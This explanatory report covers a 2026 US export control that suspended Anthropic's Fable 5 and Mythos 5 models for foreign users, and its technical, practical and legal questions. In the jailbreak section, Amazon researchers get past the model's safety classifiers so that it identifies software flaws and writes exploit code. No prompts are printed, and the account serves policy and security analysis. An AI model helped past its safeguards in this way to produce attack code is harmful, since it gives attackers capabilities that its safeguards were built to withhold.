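# US government control over foreign access to frontier AI models, and whether AI is borderless

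## How a frontier model reaches users in other countries

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. People use these models to write text and computer code, answer questions and, increasingly, carry out long tasks with little supervision. American companies, mainly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the strongest ones and have users in most countries. Hardly any of those users have a copy of the model. They use it over the internet while it runs on machines the company owns or rents, which is called hosted access.

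A company that runs a model can switch it off, and a government with power over the company can order it to do so. The US government used this power on June 12, 2026, when the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Fortune, 2026). The government had lifted the order by July 1, according to a company statement carried by MLex (2026), a regulatory news service. Whether such control can work, and whether it is wise, depends largely on what passes between a user abroad and the model.

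### One request from Paris

When a user in Paris types a question into the app for Claude, Anthropic's family of models, the app sends it over an encrypted connection to a server, along with the earlier turns of the conversation and any attached files. The server checks which account the request comes from. Software then splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into numbers. The server's chips use those numbers and the model's weights, the enormous set of numbers that training produced, to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Engineers call this process inference. The server sends the answer back to Paris as text, usually a few words at a time.

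A program can do the same thing without an app. It sends text through the provider's API (a programming interface), with a key that identifies the customer's account, and receives text in return.

The user and the provider exchange text, and sometimes images or other files, while the model's weights stay with the provider. A user in Paris can keep every answer but needs the provider to run the model on a new question. With an open-weight model, anyone may download the weights. A user who has done so can run the model on a machine in Paris, and neither its maker nor its maker's government can turn that copy off.

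An American company's models may run on servers outside the United States. Anthropic's *Data residency* documentation says that inference "may run in any available geography" by default, so API customers who care about the location have to choose one. According to AWS's *Regional availability by models*, Amazon's cloud service Bedrock, which offers models from several companies, can process a request in one region, anywhere within a wider geography such as the EU, or anywhere in the world that it supports. The worldwide option costs less for some models. OpenAI offers eligible business and education customers of ChatGPT inference that takes place only in their own region. Requests from American customers may also leave the country, since Anthropic makes US-only inference an optional setting for some enterprise customers. Anthropic's *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are* distinguishes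 where the company stores prompts and outputs from where Claude processes them, so a French firm could have its answers computed in one country and its transcripts stored in another.

When a server in Germany handles a request from a user in Paris, no text crosses the Atlantic. The model's weights crossed earlier, when the provider copied them to the German server for its own use. The location of the server is therefore a poor basis for a rule about foreign users. An American company still operates the model and decides which accounts may use it, wherever the server is.

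Other companies often stand between the user and the model, too. Anthropic made 47% of its 2025 sales through Amazon and Google, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). The European Parliament used Claude through Amazon's Bedrock to make 2.1 million archive documents accessible, so people who consult that archive may be relying on an American model without having an account with any American AI company. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned clients in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that a bar on foreign users may extend well beyond direct logins to internal tools, autonomous agents and any other system that passes prompts to a restricted model. The provider may see only the business customer, not the end users.

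### Four points of control

A government that wants to limit what foreigners can do with frontier AI can act on the chips, the model weights, hosted access to the models, or the people who build them.

Training and running a frontier model takes very large numbers of specialized chips, and a country without them has to rent computing power or do without. The US government has required a license to send advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. *AI has granted America vast new powers*, an Economist editorial reprinted in The Straits Times in June 2026, puts US computing power at perhaps 15 times Europe's, but adds that America itself needs Dutch lithography machines and Taiwanese factories. Chip controls slow down foreigners who want to train or run their own models, but they don't directly affect a user in Paris whose questions go to the provider's chips. They can also hinder American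 providers that want to build abroad. Anthropic warned investors that future chip controls "could limit where we or our partners are able to build data centers", as quoted in IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026).

Anyone who steals or lawfully downloads a model's weights can copy the file without limit, so a control on weights has to work before the first copy gets out. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that put the weights of the most advanced closed models under a license requirement. The Trump administration announced in May 2025, just before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule. Depending on its wording, a rule on weights can also cover a provider's own copies in foreign data centers, like the German one above.

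Hosted access is the quickest kind to cut off. Because the provider handles every request, it can stop service today and restore it next month. Foreign users who lose access keep only the answers they saved. Identifying foreign users is difficult because providers know much more about accounts, payment details and network addresses than about citizenship.

The fourth point is people. Much of what it takes to build a frontier model is knowledge held by a fairly small number of researchers and engineers, and many of those at American companies are not American. A government can keep them away from restricted work or refuse them visas. The June order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The Economist argued, in an editorial reprinted by The Straits Times, that freezing research at America's best laboratory in this way would be self-defeating. Anthropic's prospectus listed immigration policy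 and visa actions against its staff among the risks to the business, IANS reported.

### Export control in plain words

The June order was an export control, a legal requirement to get government permission before sending certain things abroad or to foreigners. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) oversees export controls on civilian technology with military uses. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), it writes and enforces the detailed rules, called the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

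The rules apply to items, which can be physical goods, software or technology. Technology here means information needed to develop, produce or use something. A chip is an item, and so are confidential instructions for making one. Whether an exporter needs a license depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. BIS can grant a license, refuse it or attach conditions, and exceptions let exporters complete some transactions without applying for one.

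American rules also apply to an item after it has left the country. If a French company buys a server full of controlled American chips and later sells it to a buyer in a third country, the sale is a re-export, and the company may need a license from BIS even though no American took part.

Under the EAR, a foreign person is broadly anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident (a green-card holder) or a protected refugee. Companies not organized under US law also count. The test for individuals is legal status, not location, so a French engineer on a work visa in San Francisco is a foreign person, while an American living in Paris is not. Sending an item to the American in Paris is still an export, because the item leaves the US. Accounts of the June order use the phrase "foreign national", which is ordinarily broader because it includes green-card holders.

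If a company in San Francisco shows controlled technology or source code to a French engineer on its staff, the US Bureau of Industry and Security treats the disclosure as an export to her home country, even though nothing has left the building. This is called a deemed export, and the reasoning is that she can take the knowledge with her. For AI companies with international staff, this rule can matter as much as controls on the products they ship.

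Chips fit these categories easily, and the deemed export category was created for cases like the engineer's. Hosted access fits less well because the user receives the model's output but not the model itself. Whether that counts as an export is legally disputed.

### How much use lies abroad

The most often cited figure, that about 80% of Anthropic's consumer use is overseas, comes from the company itself. Anthropic put the share at "nearly 80 percent" in a September 26, 2025 announcement about its expansion abroad (Reuters, *Anthropic to triple international workforce as AI models drive growth outside US*, 2025). The data had appeared eleven days earlier in an edition of its Economic Index, which tracks how people use Claude (Anthropic, 2025). The United States accounted for 21.6% of use on Claude.ai, the consumer service, and other countries for the remaining 78.4%. India, Brazil, Japan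 and South Korea had the next largest shares, which were close to one another. The Economist repeated the 80% figure in June 2026 without dating it.

Anthropic also adjusted these shares for each country's working-age population. Israel, Singapore, Australia, New Zealand and South Korea then ranked highest. A country with 1% higher GDP per head had about 0.7% higher use per head. The countries that a general cutoff would affect most for their size are therefore mostly American allies and close partners.

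Use abroad is also spread across many countries. Anthropic (2026) analyzed a sample of a million consumer conversations with Claude from November 2025. The United States had the largest share, followed by India (5.8%), Japan, the United Kingdom and South Korea. On these figures, restricting any one foreign country would affect less than 6% of consumer conversations, while restricting all of them would affect roughly four in five.

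The United States accounted for nearly two-thirds of Anthropic's sales in 2025, Reuters reported from the company's confidential filing. Total revenue was nearly $4.6 billion, so foreign customers brought in over $1.5 billion. About $3.8 billion of the total came from customers who pay by how much they use, and only $789 million came from subscriptions. The 80% describes conversations on the consumer service, many of which presumably earn little or nothing, so it does not measure the share of the business at stake. The 2025 split may be out of date, since Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 alone. These figures cover only Anthropic, and the pattern for ChatGPT or Google's Gemini could be quite different.

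### Two meanings of "borderless"

Figures like these often lead people to call AI borderless. They may mean that states cannot enforce borders on AI, or that states should not impose them even where they could.

The claim that controls cannot be enforced is strongest for weights that are already public, since nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. The Economist compares them to modern cryptography, whose methods the US government tried and failed to contain. The claim looks much weaker for hosted models. In *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, Michael Froman, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, concluded from the June order that the US government had shown both the will and the capacity to deny foreigners access. He also thought it nearly impossible to sort the users of such a widely distributed product by nationality at short notice,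 and Anthropic in fact shut the two models off for everybody, Americans included. Apparently, a government can cut off access for everyone much more easily than it can decide, person by person, who keeps it. The 80% figure measures how far AI crosses borders while the providers allow it, so it is weak evidence of what would happen if they stopped.

The policy claim depends on other things, such as how dangerous the models are, who is harmed by losing access to them, and what allies do afterwards. The Economist argues that a model able to disable critical infrastructure is too dangerous for public use, and that America should not give other countries a reason to team up with China. Froman expects some governments to accept weaker models in exchange for control over them.

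Whether Washington can cut off foreign users of hosted models and whether it should are separate questions. Someone may think it can but shouldn't, or may want strict borders but doubt they would last a year. But a restriction that leaks badly burdens the people who obey it and misses the ones it was meant for, which is a good reason not to impose it. Even so, a leaky restriction can delay access, and in some fields a short delay matters a lot. The Straits Times gives the example of a hacker who has version 5 of a model while the defender has only version 4. If the newer version finds just one more flaw, the defender loses. The value of a restriction therefore depends heavily on how long everyone else takes to catch up.

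## Carrying out an order that bars foreign users

The order of June 12, 2026 was the first time the US government had used export controls to stop access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use, as Nolan (2026) noted in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model*. It kept two models offline for 18 days. People on both sides have since described it in enough detail to show what such an order requires of a company, but they disagree on many points, including what happened in the hours before it arrived.

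### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic had announced its first Mythos model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026. The model was so good at finding software flaws that the company kept it from the public and gave it to selected firms, which used it to search their own code under an arrangement called Project Glasswing. The models that the government restricted in June were newer, but press reports that say only "Mythos" sometimes don't make the difference clear.

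Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two are the same model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive work, while Fable 5 was released to the general public. Fable's safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block the model's answer when the user seems to want help with a cyberattack. Anthropic set the classifiers to also block many harmless requests, so that a trick that got slightly past them would still not get a dangerous answer.

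The US government and the UK's AI Security Institute had tested Fable before the launch. A source close to Anthropic said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the company had told the government about the planned release several times and heard no objection. Sources in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) said the government had made clear to Anthropic that the release would be the first test of President Trump's June 2 executive order on AI. Under that order, companies may voluntarily submit advanced models for government review before release.

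On Thursday, June 11, Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy told officials that his researchers had got past Fable's safeguards. Amazon sells Anthropic's models through its cloud service and has invested at least $13 billion in the company. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, describe the warning as almost an accident, since Jassy was on a call with the White House about something else when officials encouraged him to take the matter to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. A person familiar with Amazon's discussions instead told Politico that the administration had asked Amazon for feedback (*Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic*, 2026). At least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' sources.

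Accounts of Friday, June 12 diverge further. An administration official told Axios that officials had spent hours early in the day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told the same reporters that the company got a call at 1 p.m. Eastern time giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then joined three calls with about half a dozen senior officials, including Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. They urged him to withdraw the model voluntarily while the company worked on the problem with the government. A senior White House official told Politico that Amodei asked for more time and information and made no promise, and that Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision".

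Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Some later summaries count the 90-minute deadline from the letter, but by the company's account it ran from the 1 p.m. call and had passed almost three hours before the letter arrived. Bloomberg obtained the letter and quoted it in a story that The Straits Times ran as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Lutnick required Anthropic to get an individual license before exporting Fable 5 or Mythos 5 "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The requirement applied until further notice, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties for breaking it. By about 10 p.m. Anthropic had switched off both models for everyone and left its other models running.

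### What the jailbreak showed

A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Prompts from Amazon's researchers had led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Both sides seem to accept this much.

Lutnick wrote that the models could end up with military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Reuters, in the Miami Herald, 2026). Anthropic complained that he gave no specifics. A White House official told Politico that officials had privately checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency, the main US agency for electronic spying, and felt that they had "proof". Administration officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround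 that gave access to the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. If so, the distinction between Fable and Mythos no longer held, and anyone with an account could use abilities that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release. Officials had also heard Amodei compare the dangers of this technology to a nuclear bomb, so his reluctance to take the model down baffled them.

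Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow. In a statement on the night of the shutdown, it said the demonstration it had seen turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without any bypass. On June 30, after two weeks of reviewing the evidence with Amazon and the government, it reported that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had all identified the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, including its own small model Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart.

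These tests come from the company whose product was at stake, but they are specific, and the government could repeat them. Some outsiders backed Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions that ordinary defenders ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. The government has not responded in comparable detail. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026). Asked by members who had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models. According to Anthropic, CAISI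 tested both Fable's original safeguards and the improved ones and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

The comparison with other models weakens the case that Amazon's finding was a threat. If a Chinese model could do the same work, Chinese military intelligence didn't need a Claude account for it. But the comparison covers only what Amazon's researchers got out of Fable. An official could reasonably see a bypass found within two days of launch as a sign of worse ones to come, and Anthropic itself has said that someone will probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Much of the dispute was therefore about what to infer from one small failure and whether the model should stay online while people learned more. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no company could release a new model, because every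 safeguard in use has such weaknesses. I think the evidence now public favors Anthropic on Amazon's finding but doesn't settle the wider risk.

The two sides also disagree about motives. A senior White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort" after hours of begging, while a person close to Anthropic said there had been no begging, "just a declared 90 minute deadline". David Sacks, an adviser to Trump who had often attacked the company, wrote that Amodei had refused either to fix the problem or to withdraw the model. Sources close to Anthropic deny that he refused. Critics of the order pointed to an earlier quarrel, in which the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company would not let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Sacks said the quarrel had nothing to do with the order. Nolan reported that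 Dean Ball, a former Trump official, could not tell whether he was watching "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery".

Some evidence suggests that a security concern predated Amazon's warning. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable's release, after Anthropic had added about 50 organizations to a list of Mythos users that the government had already approved. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports a suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access, but Semafor could not establish which group it was or how it got in. Anthropic told Semafor that the White House had never raised Chinese access in their conversations.

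### Why Americans lost access too

Lutnick's letter required a license to send the models anywhere outside the United States, even to Americans, or to give them to a foreign person anywhere. An American on holiday in Rome therefore lost the right to use Fable, as did an Indian student on a visa in Boston. The letter did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans at home.

Anthropic could probably have blocked most connections from abroad that evening. It already prohibits use from within China, and providers routinely restrict services by location. The student in Boston was harder to identify as foreign, because her connection, phone number and perhaps bank card all looked American. Anthropic said the order took effect immediately and that the company "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*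 (2026), a law firm's note to clients, gives the same explanation for the worldwide shutdown.

If Anthropic had blocked foreign connections, left everyone else online and dealt with visa holders later, it would have violated the letter immediately. It was under threat of prosecution, and officials were already accusing it of not taking them seriously. Commerce might have tolerated an honest effort, but Lutnick offered no grace period. Herrera and Nolan write that Anthropic interpreted the directive as an effective ban on the models, which suggests some room for another reading. With less than five hours between the letter and the shutdown, switching off the models was the only course certain to comply.

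### What a provider can check

An ordinary account does not record whether its holder is a foreign person, so a provider has to infer this from other facts or ask for proof. The four kinds of evidence below fail in different ways.

| Evidence | What it shows | Foreign persons it lets through | Permitted users it blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network location | Roughly where a connection enters the internet | Visa holders in the United States; people abroad who connect through an American server | Americans at home whose company network or privacy service runs through another country |
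| Payment country | Where the customer's bank or billing address is | Visa holders with American bank accounts | Americans at home who pay with a foreign card |
| Identity documents | Citizenship or immigration status, if the person has the right document | People with forged documents or someone else's account | Citizens without a passport to hand; green-card holders who show only a foreign passport |
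| Company ownership | Who controls a business customer | Foreign staff of American companies | American subsidiaries of foreign groups |

Checking a user's network location is inexpensive and works immediately, but it shows only where the user is. Payment details are unavailable for people who use a free service. Company ownership can mislead in both directions, because the export rules classify a company by where it is organized, not by who owns it. A Delaware subsidiary of a German manufacturer counts as American, yet half its engineers may be on visas.

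Checking documents comes closest to what Lutnick required, but documents are slow to collect and unpleasant to hand over. An ordinary driver's license doesn't prove citizenship, and many Americans have no passport, so a provider would have to accept birth certificates, naturalization papers and several kinds of immigration document, and would need a way to detect fakes. It would then hold sensitive records that could attract thieves. Even a perfect check would verify only the person who opened the account, which a family or an office may share.

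Anthropic said it had deployed Fable to "hundreds of millions of people", and it reports that 80% of its consumer use comes from abroad. To illustrate the scale, suppose that a model has 200 million users, that 80% of them are foreign, and that the provider's nationality check is wrong 1% of the time for foreigners and Americans alike.

- Foreign users: 200 million × 0.80 = 160 million. The check wrongly admits 1% of them, or 1.6 million people.
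- American users: 200 million × 0.20 = 40 million. The check wrongly blocks 1% of them, or 400,000 people.

If a check were right 99 times in 100, about one in every 26 people admitted would still be a foreigner. To admit only 1,000 foreigners, the provider would need an error rate of one in 160,000. It could get closer to that rate by demanding more proof, but it would then turn away more Americans, because some have unusual papers or none.

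Blocking by location does no better in this example. If 2 million of the 160 million foreigners live in the United States, even a perfect location check would let all 2 million through. Checking documents would also be slow. Even at a million people a day, which would be remarkably fast, a provider would need 40 days to check the 40 million Americans, more than twice as long as the order lasted.

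The example also assumes that mistakes are random, but in practice they wouldn't be. A military intelligence service can buy an American identity or recruit someone who has one, while a nurse in Lyon will just see a notice that the model is unavailable. The 1.6 million people the check missed would therefore probably include a disproportionate number of those officials wanted to stop, and the 158.4 million it correctly turned away would be almost entirely people of no concern to them. Such a check still has some value because it makes access harder and leaves a record, but its overall error rate is a poor measure of how well it protects against spies.

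### Foreign staff and business customers

The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, who would have been much easier to identify than its foreign users. American employers must record at hiring whether a worker is a citizen, a permanent resident or someone else with permission to work, so Anthropic could presumably have drawn up a list of the affected employees within a day. It would then have had to remove protected refugees from the list.

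Such a list is much harder to act on than to write. Axios reported that many of Anthropic's workers were born abroad and need its models to do their jobs. Someone who maintains a model may have a user account, permission to read the source code and access to the servers that hold the weights, and a company would have to find and close each of these separately. It would also lose those people's help with the defect that had alarmed the government. Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign staff for Mythos 5 on June 26, but Mayer Brown notes that his second letter did not address exemptions for Fable. For most of the 18 days, then, Anthropic presumably had to repair Fable's safeguards without letting its foreign engineers use Fable.

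Companies that had built Fable into their own products faced a similar task. Greenberg Traurig advised them to find every direct and indirect connection to the two models, including software that switches to the newest Claude model automatically. The firm also advised them to identify which foreign employees and contractors could reach the models, redirect or disable the connections, and record when access stopped and which model replaced it. Customers that bought access through an intermediary had to make sure it had stopped passing requests to a suspended model.

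Because Anthropic had closed the models to everyone, most customers only had to find a substitute. A selective cutoff would have required them to check their users' nationality themselves, since a bank knows which of its employees are on visas and Anthropic does not. Relying on customers' checks might be the most workable way to enforce a bar on foreign persons among business users. The provider would admit only companies that had signed a declaration about their staff, and the companies would be responsible for its accuracy. This system would take weeks to set up, though, and would not cover the millions of people who sign up as individuals.

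Commerce first relaxed the order by approving a list of named organizations. On June 26 it removed the Mythos 5 license requirement for those organizations and their foreign employees, according to the text quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). A provider can follow an instruction like that without checking individual users' nationality.

### The terms of return

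Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington over the weekend after the shutdown, and they met Commerce Department officials on Monday, June 15. By Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse, according to Herrera and Nolan. Officials reportedly insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many AI security specialists say no one knows how to build. On Thursday Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal to restore access and develop a shared way of judging how serious a future jailbreak is.

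Working with the government, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. When it blocks a request to Fable, the user gets a notice and the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. The new classifier also interrupts more harmless coding and debugging work than the old one did.

Lutnick withdrew the license requirement for both models on June 30. Fable 5 returned on July 1 for users worldwide on Anthropic's own services, and the company said it would restore access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as quickly as possible. Access to Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organizations, as it had been before the order. Lutnick announced the change on X, writing that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government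 standoff* (Bove, 2026).

The withdrawal came with conditions. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026). He reserved the right to bring back the license requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments" (Spencer Fane, *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*, 2026). Spencer Fane, a law firm, points out that he defined no criteria for reimposing the requirement and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. The precise terms of Anthropic's commitments are also secret, so outsiders could not tell whether the company had broken them.

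Anthropic published its own, longer version of what it would do. It promised government testers early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff on hand to help, whenever a model advances abilities that matter for national security. It will tell the government about significant jailbreaks and set aside computing power for joint research. With Amazon, Microsoft and Google, it also began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which had been missing in June. The draft scores four things:

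- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn the result into a real attack
- how easily other people can find or learn the technique

On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon finding would score close to zero on the first item, since weaker models could do the same things. Officials who believed the jailbreak had unlocked Mythos's full abilities would have scored it near the top. A common scale wouldn't have settled that disagreement, but both sides would have had to say what they thought the jailbreak made possible, and the government could have been asked to show its evidence before the models went offline.

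None of the published conditions mention nationality. Fable's foreign users returned on July 1 under the same rules as Americans, and Anthropic did not announce a system for telling them apart. If Commerce reimposed the requirement with immediate effect, the company would probably have to switch off the models for everyone again, unless it had built such a system by then. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that similar actions could occur in the future, according to *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*, a Reuters story published in Mint.

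## Finding a basis in export law

Anthropic negotiated with Commerce instead of challenging the June order in court, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer noted in an article on Mondaq. Officials therefore lifted the order without having to defend its legal reasoning against Anthropic. The reasoning still matters to every American provider because Lutnick reserved the right to use it again.

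In his June 12 letter he cited two powers. Section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA allows Commerce to put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR allows BIS to notify a company, in a private notice called an "is-informed" letter, that it needs a license for particular transactions because an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries. Both powers apply to exports and reexports of items, and to transfers between users inside a foreign country. A government lawyer defending the June order or writing another must show that a hosted model is an item, that a foreigner who uses it receives an export, and that at least one of the two powers covers every foreign person.

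### Whether a model is an item

A model must be a commodity, software or technology to count as an item under the EAR, but it does not have to appear on BIS's control list. Most American products fall into a residual category called EAR99. They usually need no license, but BIS can still restrict them for particular users or uses. Fable 5 could therefore count as an item even though it was not listed before June.

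The lawyer does have to say what sort of item Fable is, and a hosted model consists of weights, the programs that run them, and the safeguards around both. The weights fit best under technology, which ECRA limits to information "necessary" for developing, producing or using something. Rozenshtein, a University of Minnesota law professor who thinks the government's framework is at least plausible, calls the weights the cleanest fit for export control in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). BIS also treated weights as technology in January 2025, when it added some to its control list.

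The difficulty is the word "necessary". A blueprint is necessary for making a particular engine, but it is less clear what Fable's weights are necessary for. Mayer Brown points out in its client note, republished by Mondaq, that Lutnick did not name any controlled item that the models help people develop, produce or use. The government could answer that the weights are necessary for using the model itself, but then it has to explain what sort of item the model is, which was the original problem. Or it could answer that they are necessary for building cyberattack tools, but that is a small part of what people do with Fable. The EAR's definition of technology does list "models" as a form technology can take, but Mayer Brown traces the word back to at least 1996, so its drafters did not have AI models in mind.

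Calling Fable software would avoid this problem, because software doesn't have to be necessary for anything else, but it would create a worse one in controlling access by foreigners inside the United States. The deemed export rule covers technology and source code (the instructions programmers write and read). It expressly excludes object code (the version a computer executes), according to *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog. If Fable is object code, Commerce had no authority over the Indian student in Boston. Lutnick's order therefore depends on treating the model as technology.

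The Harvard Law Review essay also suggests a possible defense for Anthropic. Section 734.7 of the EAR excludes published software and technology, and Anthropic had offered Fable to the whole public. This argument is weak for the model's weights, which Anthropic never gave to its customers. It is stronger if Commerce maintains that using Fable releases its technology to the user, because Anthropic had by then let anyone with an account use it. The government could reply that publication means unrestricted further distribution, whereas Fable's customers accept terms of service. The argument does not help with Mythos 5, which was never available to the public.

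The government has a good case that export law covers model weights, but a much weaker case that it covers anything more. Lutnick imposed his requirement on the two models by name, not on their weights, which according to Mayer Brown would make this the first time Commerce has treated an AI model itself as controlled technology.

### The rule that listed model weights

The Biden administration's January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule was mostly about chips, but it also put model weights on the export control list as a type of computer technology, under entry 4E091. The entry covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but not weights that anyone could download. The rule also added section 734.9(l), which extended American jurisdiction to some weights produced abroad with American technology.

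This was much more precise than the June letter. BIS published both the item to be controlled, model weights, and a threshold that a developer could calculate before training. A company could tell whether it was sending weights. The entry would have applied when an American provider copied its weights to a server in Germany or gave a French engineer in San Francisco access to the file. It would not have cut off a user in Paris, who receives no weights.

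BIS promised in May 2025 to rescind the rule and did not enforce it after that, but it removed the text only on November 19, 2026, in a new rule on access to advanced chips, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Entry 4E091 was therefore still in the regulations on the day of Lutnick's letter, although Rozenshtein and the Harvard Law Review essay both treated it in June as already gone. Fable's training presumably exceeded the entry's threshold. Citing the entry would have embarrassed the administration, which had said that the rule "stifled American innovation". It would also have done little, because the entry could reach Anthropic's foreign engineers and foreign data centers but not its foreign customers.

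Since November 19 the control list has had no entry for model weights. Mayer Brown suggests BIS could publish one under 0Y521, a holding category for items that have no permanent place on the list yet. BIS would first have to identify the technical features that make a model worrying. Every developer could then check whether its own models were covered, which was not possible under the June letter.

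### Whether using a model from abroad is an export

Lutnick treated foreign access to the two models as both an ordinary export and a deemed export. His partial relief of June 26, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, covered "deemed exports and reexports" of Mythos 5 to approved organizations and their foreign employees. Since relief is needed only where a requirement applies, Commerce evidently considered it an export when a foreign engineer at an American power company types a question into Mythos. Tech Policy Press describes this logic as treating access to an ability like a transfer of controlled know-how.

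For 17 years, BIS had told cloud companies something different in advisory opinions, letters that each answer one company's question about its own situation.

BIS (2009) told a firm that rented out computing power that this service was not subject to the EAR because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". If the provider also sent the customer controlled software, or unpublished manuals and technical advice on how to use the system, that part would be subject to the EAR. BIS also said the firm did not need to find out its customers' nationality. In June 2026 Anthropic shut down two models for everyone because it had no reliable way to find out its users' nationality.

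If someone breaks export law through a cloud service, it is usually the customer rather than the provider. López-Casero (2011), in *The export control implications of cloud computing*, gives the example of an American company that stores controlled technical data on an American provider's servers, from which a third party in India downloads it. Under the reasoning of the 2009 opinion, the government would hold the company that uploaded the data responsible. She also cautions that the opinion covers a narrow set of facts, and that BIS does not speak for the other agencies with export powers.

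In January 2011 BIS considered whether a cloud provider makes a deemed export when its foreign network administrators might see controlled technology that customers have stored. BIS said no, because the provider was not the exporter and so could not be making a deemed export. Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) criticized this reasoning because the deemed export rule is meant to cover people who export nothing in the ordinary sense. Whether or not the opinion was right, it helps Anthropic very little with its own foreign engineers, who work on Anthropic's technology rather than a customer's.

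BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) addresses the situation closest to a hosted model. A company wanted to run an online store whose customers would use programs on its servers without downloading them. Some of the programs contained encryption that certain foreign governments needed a license to receive. BIS answered that a foreign user sends data to the cloud and gets processed data back, so no software leaves the country and no license is needed. Almost the same thing happens when someone in Paris uses Claude. DeButts (2014), writing for lawyers, concluded that the three opinions together cleared providers to serve foreign customers from American servers.

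The government's best argument starts from a qualification that BIS added in 2014 without explaining it: "there may be export of technology in this context". National Law Review warned providers at the time that they could export technology through, for instance, instructions or consulting, even if they transmitted no software. An American engineer who emailed a foreign client directions for operating a controlled cyberattack tool would be exporting technology, and it is hard to see why the result should differ if the directions came from Fable. Rozenshtein thinks the EAR's definition of technology arguably includes such answers, because they are information necessary for using items that the rules already cover.

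The lawyer can also distinguish the earlier opinions on their facts. BIS warned the firm in 2009 that its obligations might change if the circumstances differed in any way from those it had described. That firm supplied computing capacity, its customers brought their own programs, and it couldn't see what they ran. Anthropic supplies the model, which produces the substance of every answer, including any exploit it writes for a customer, and it monitors conversations for misuse.

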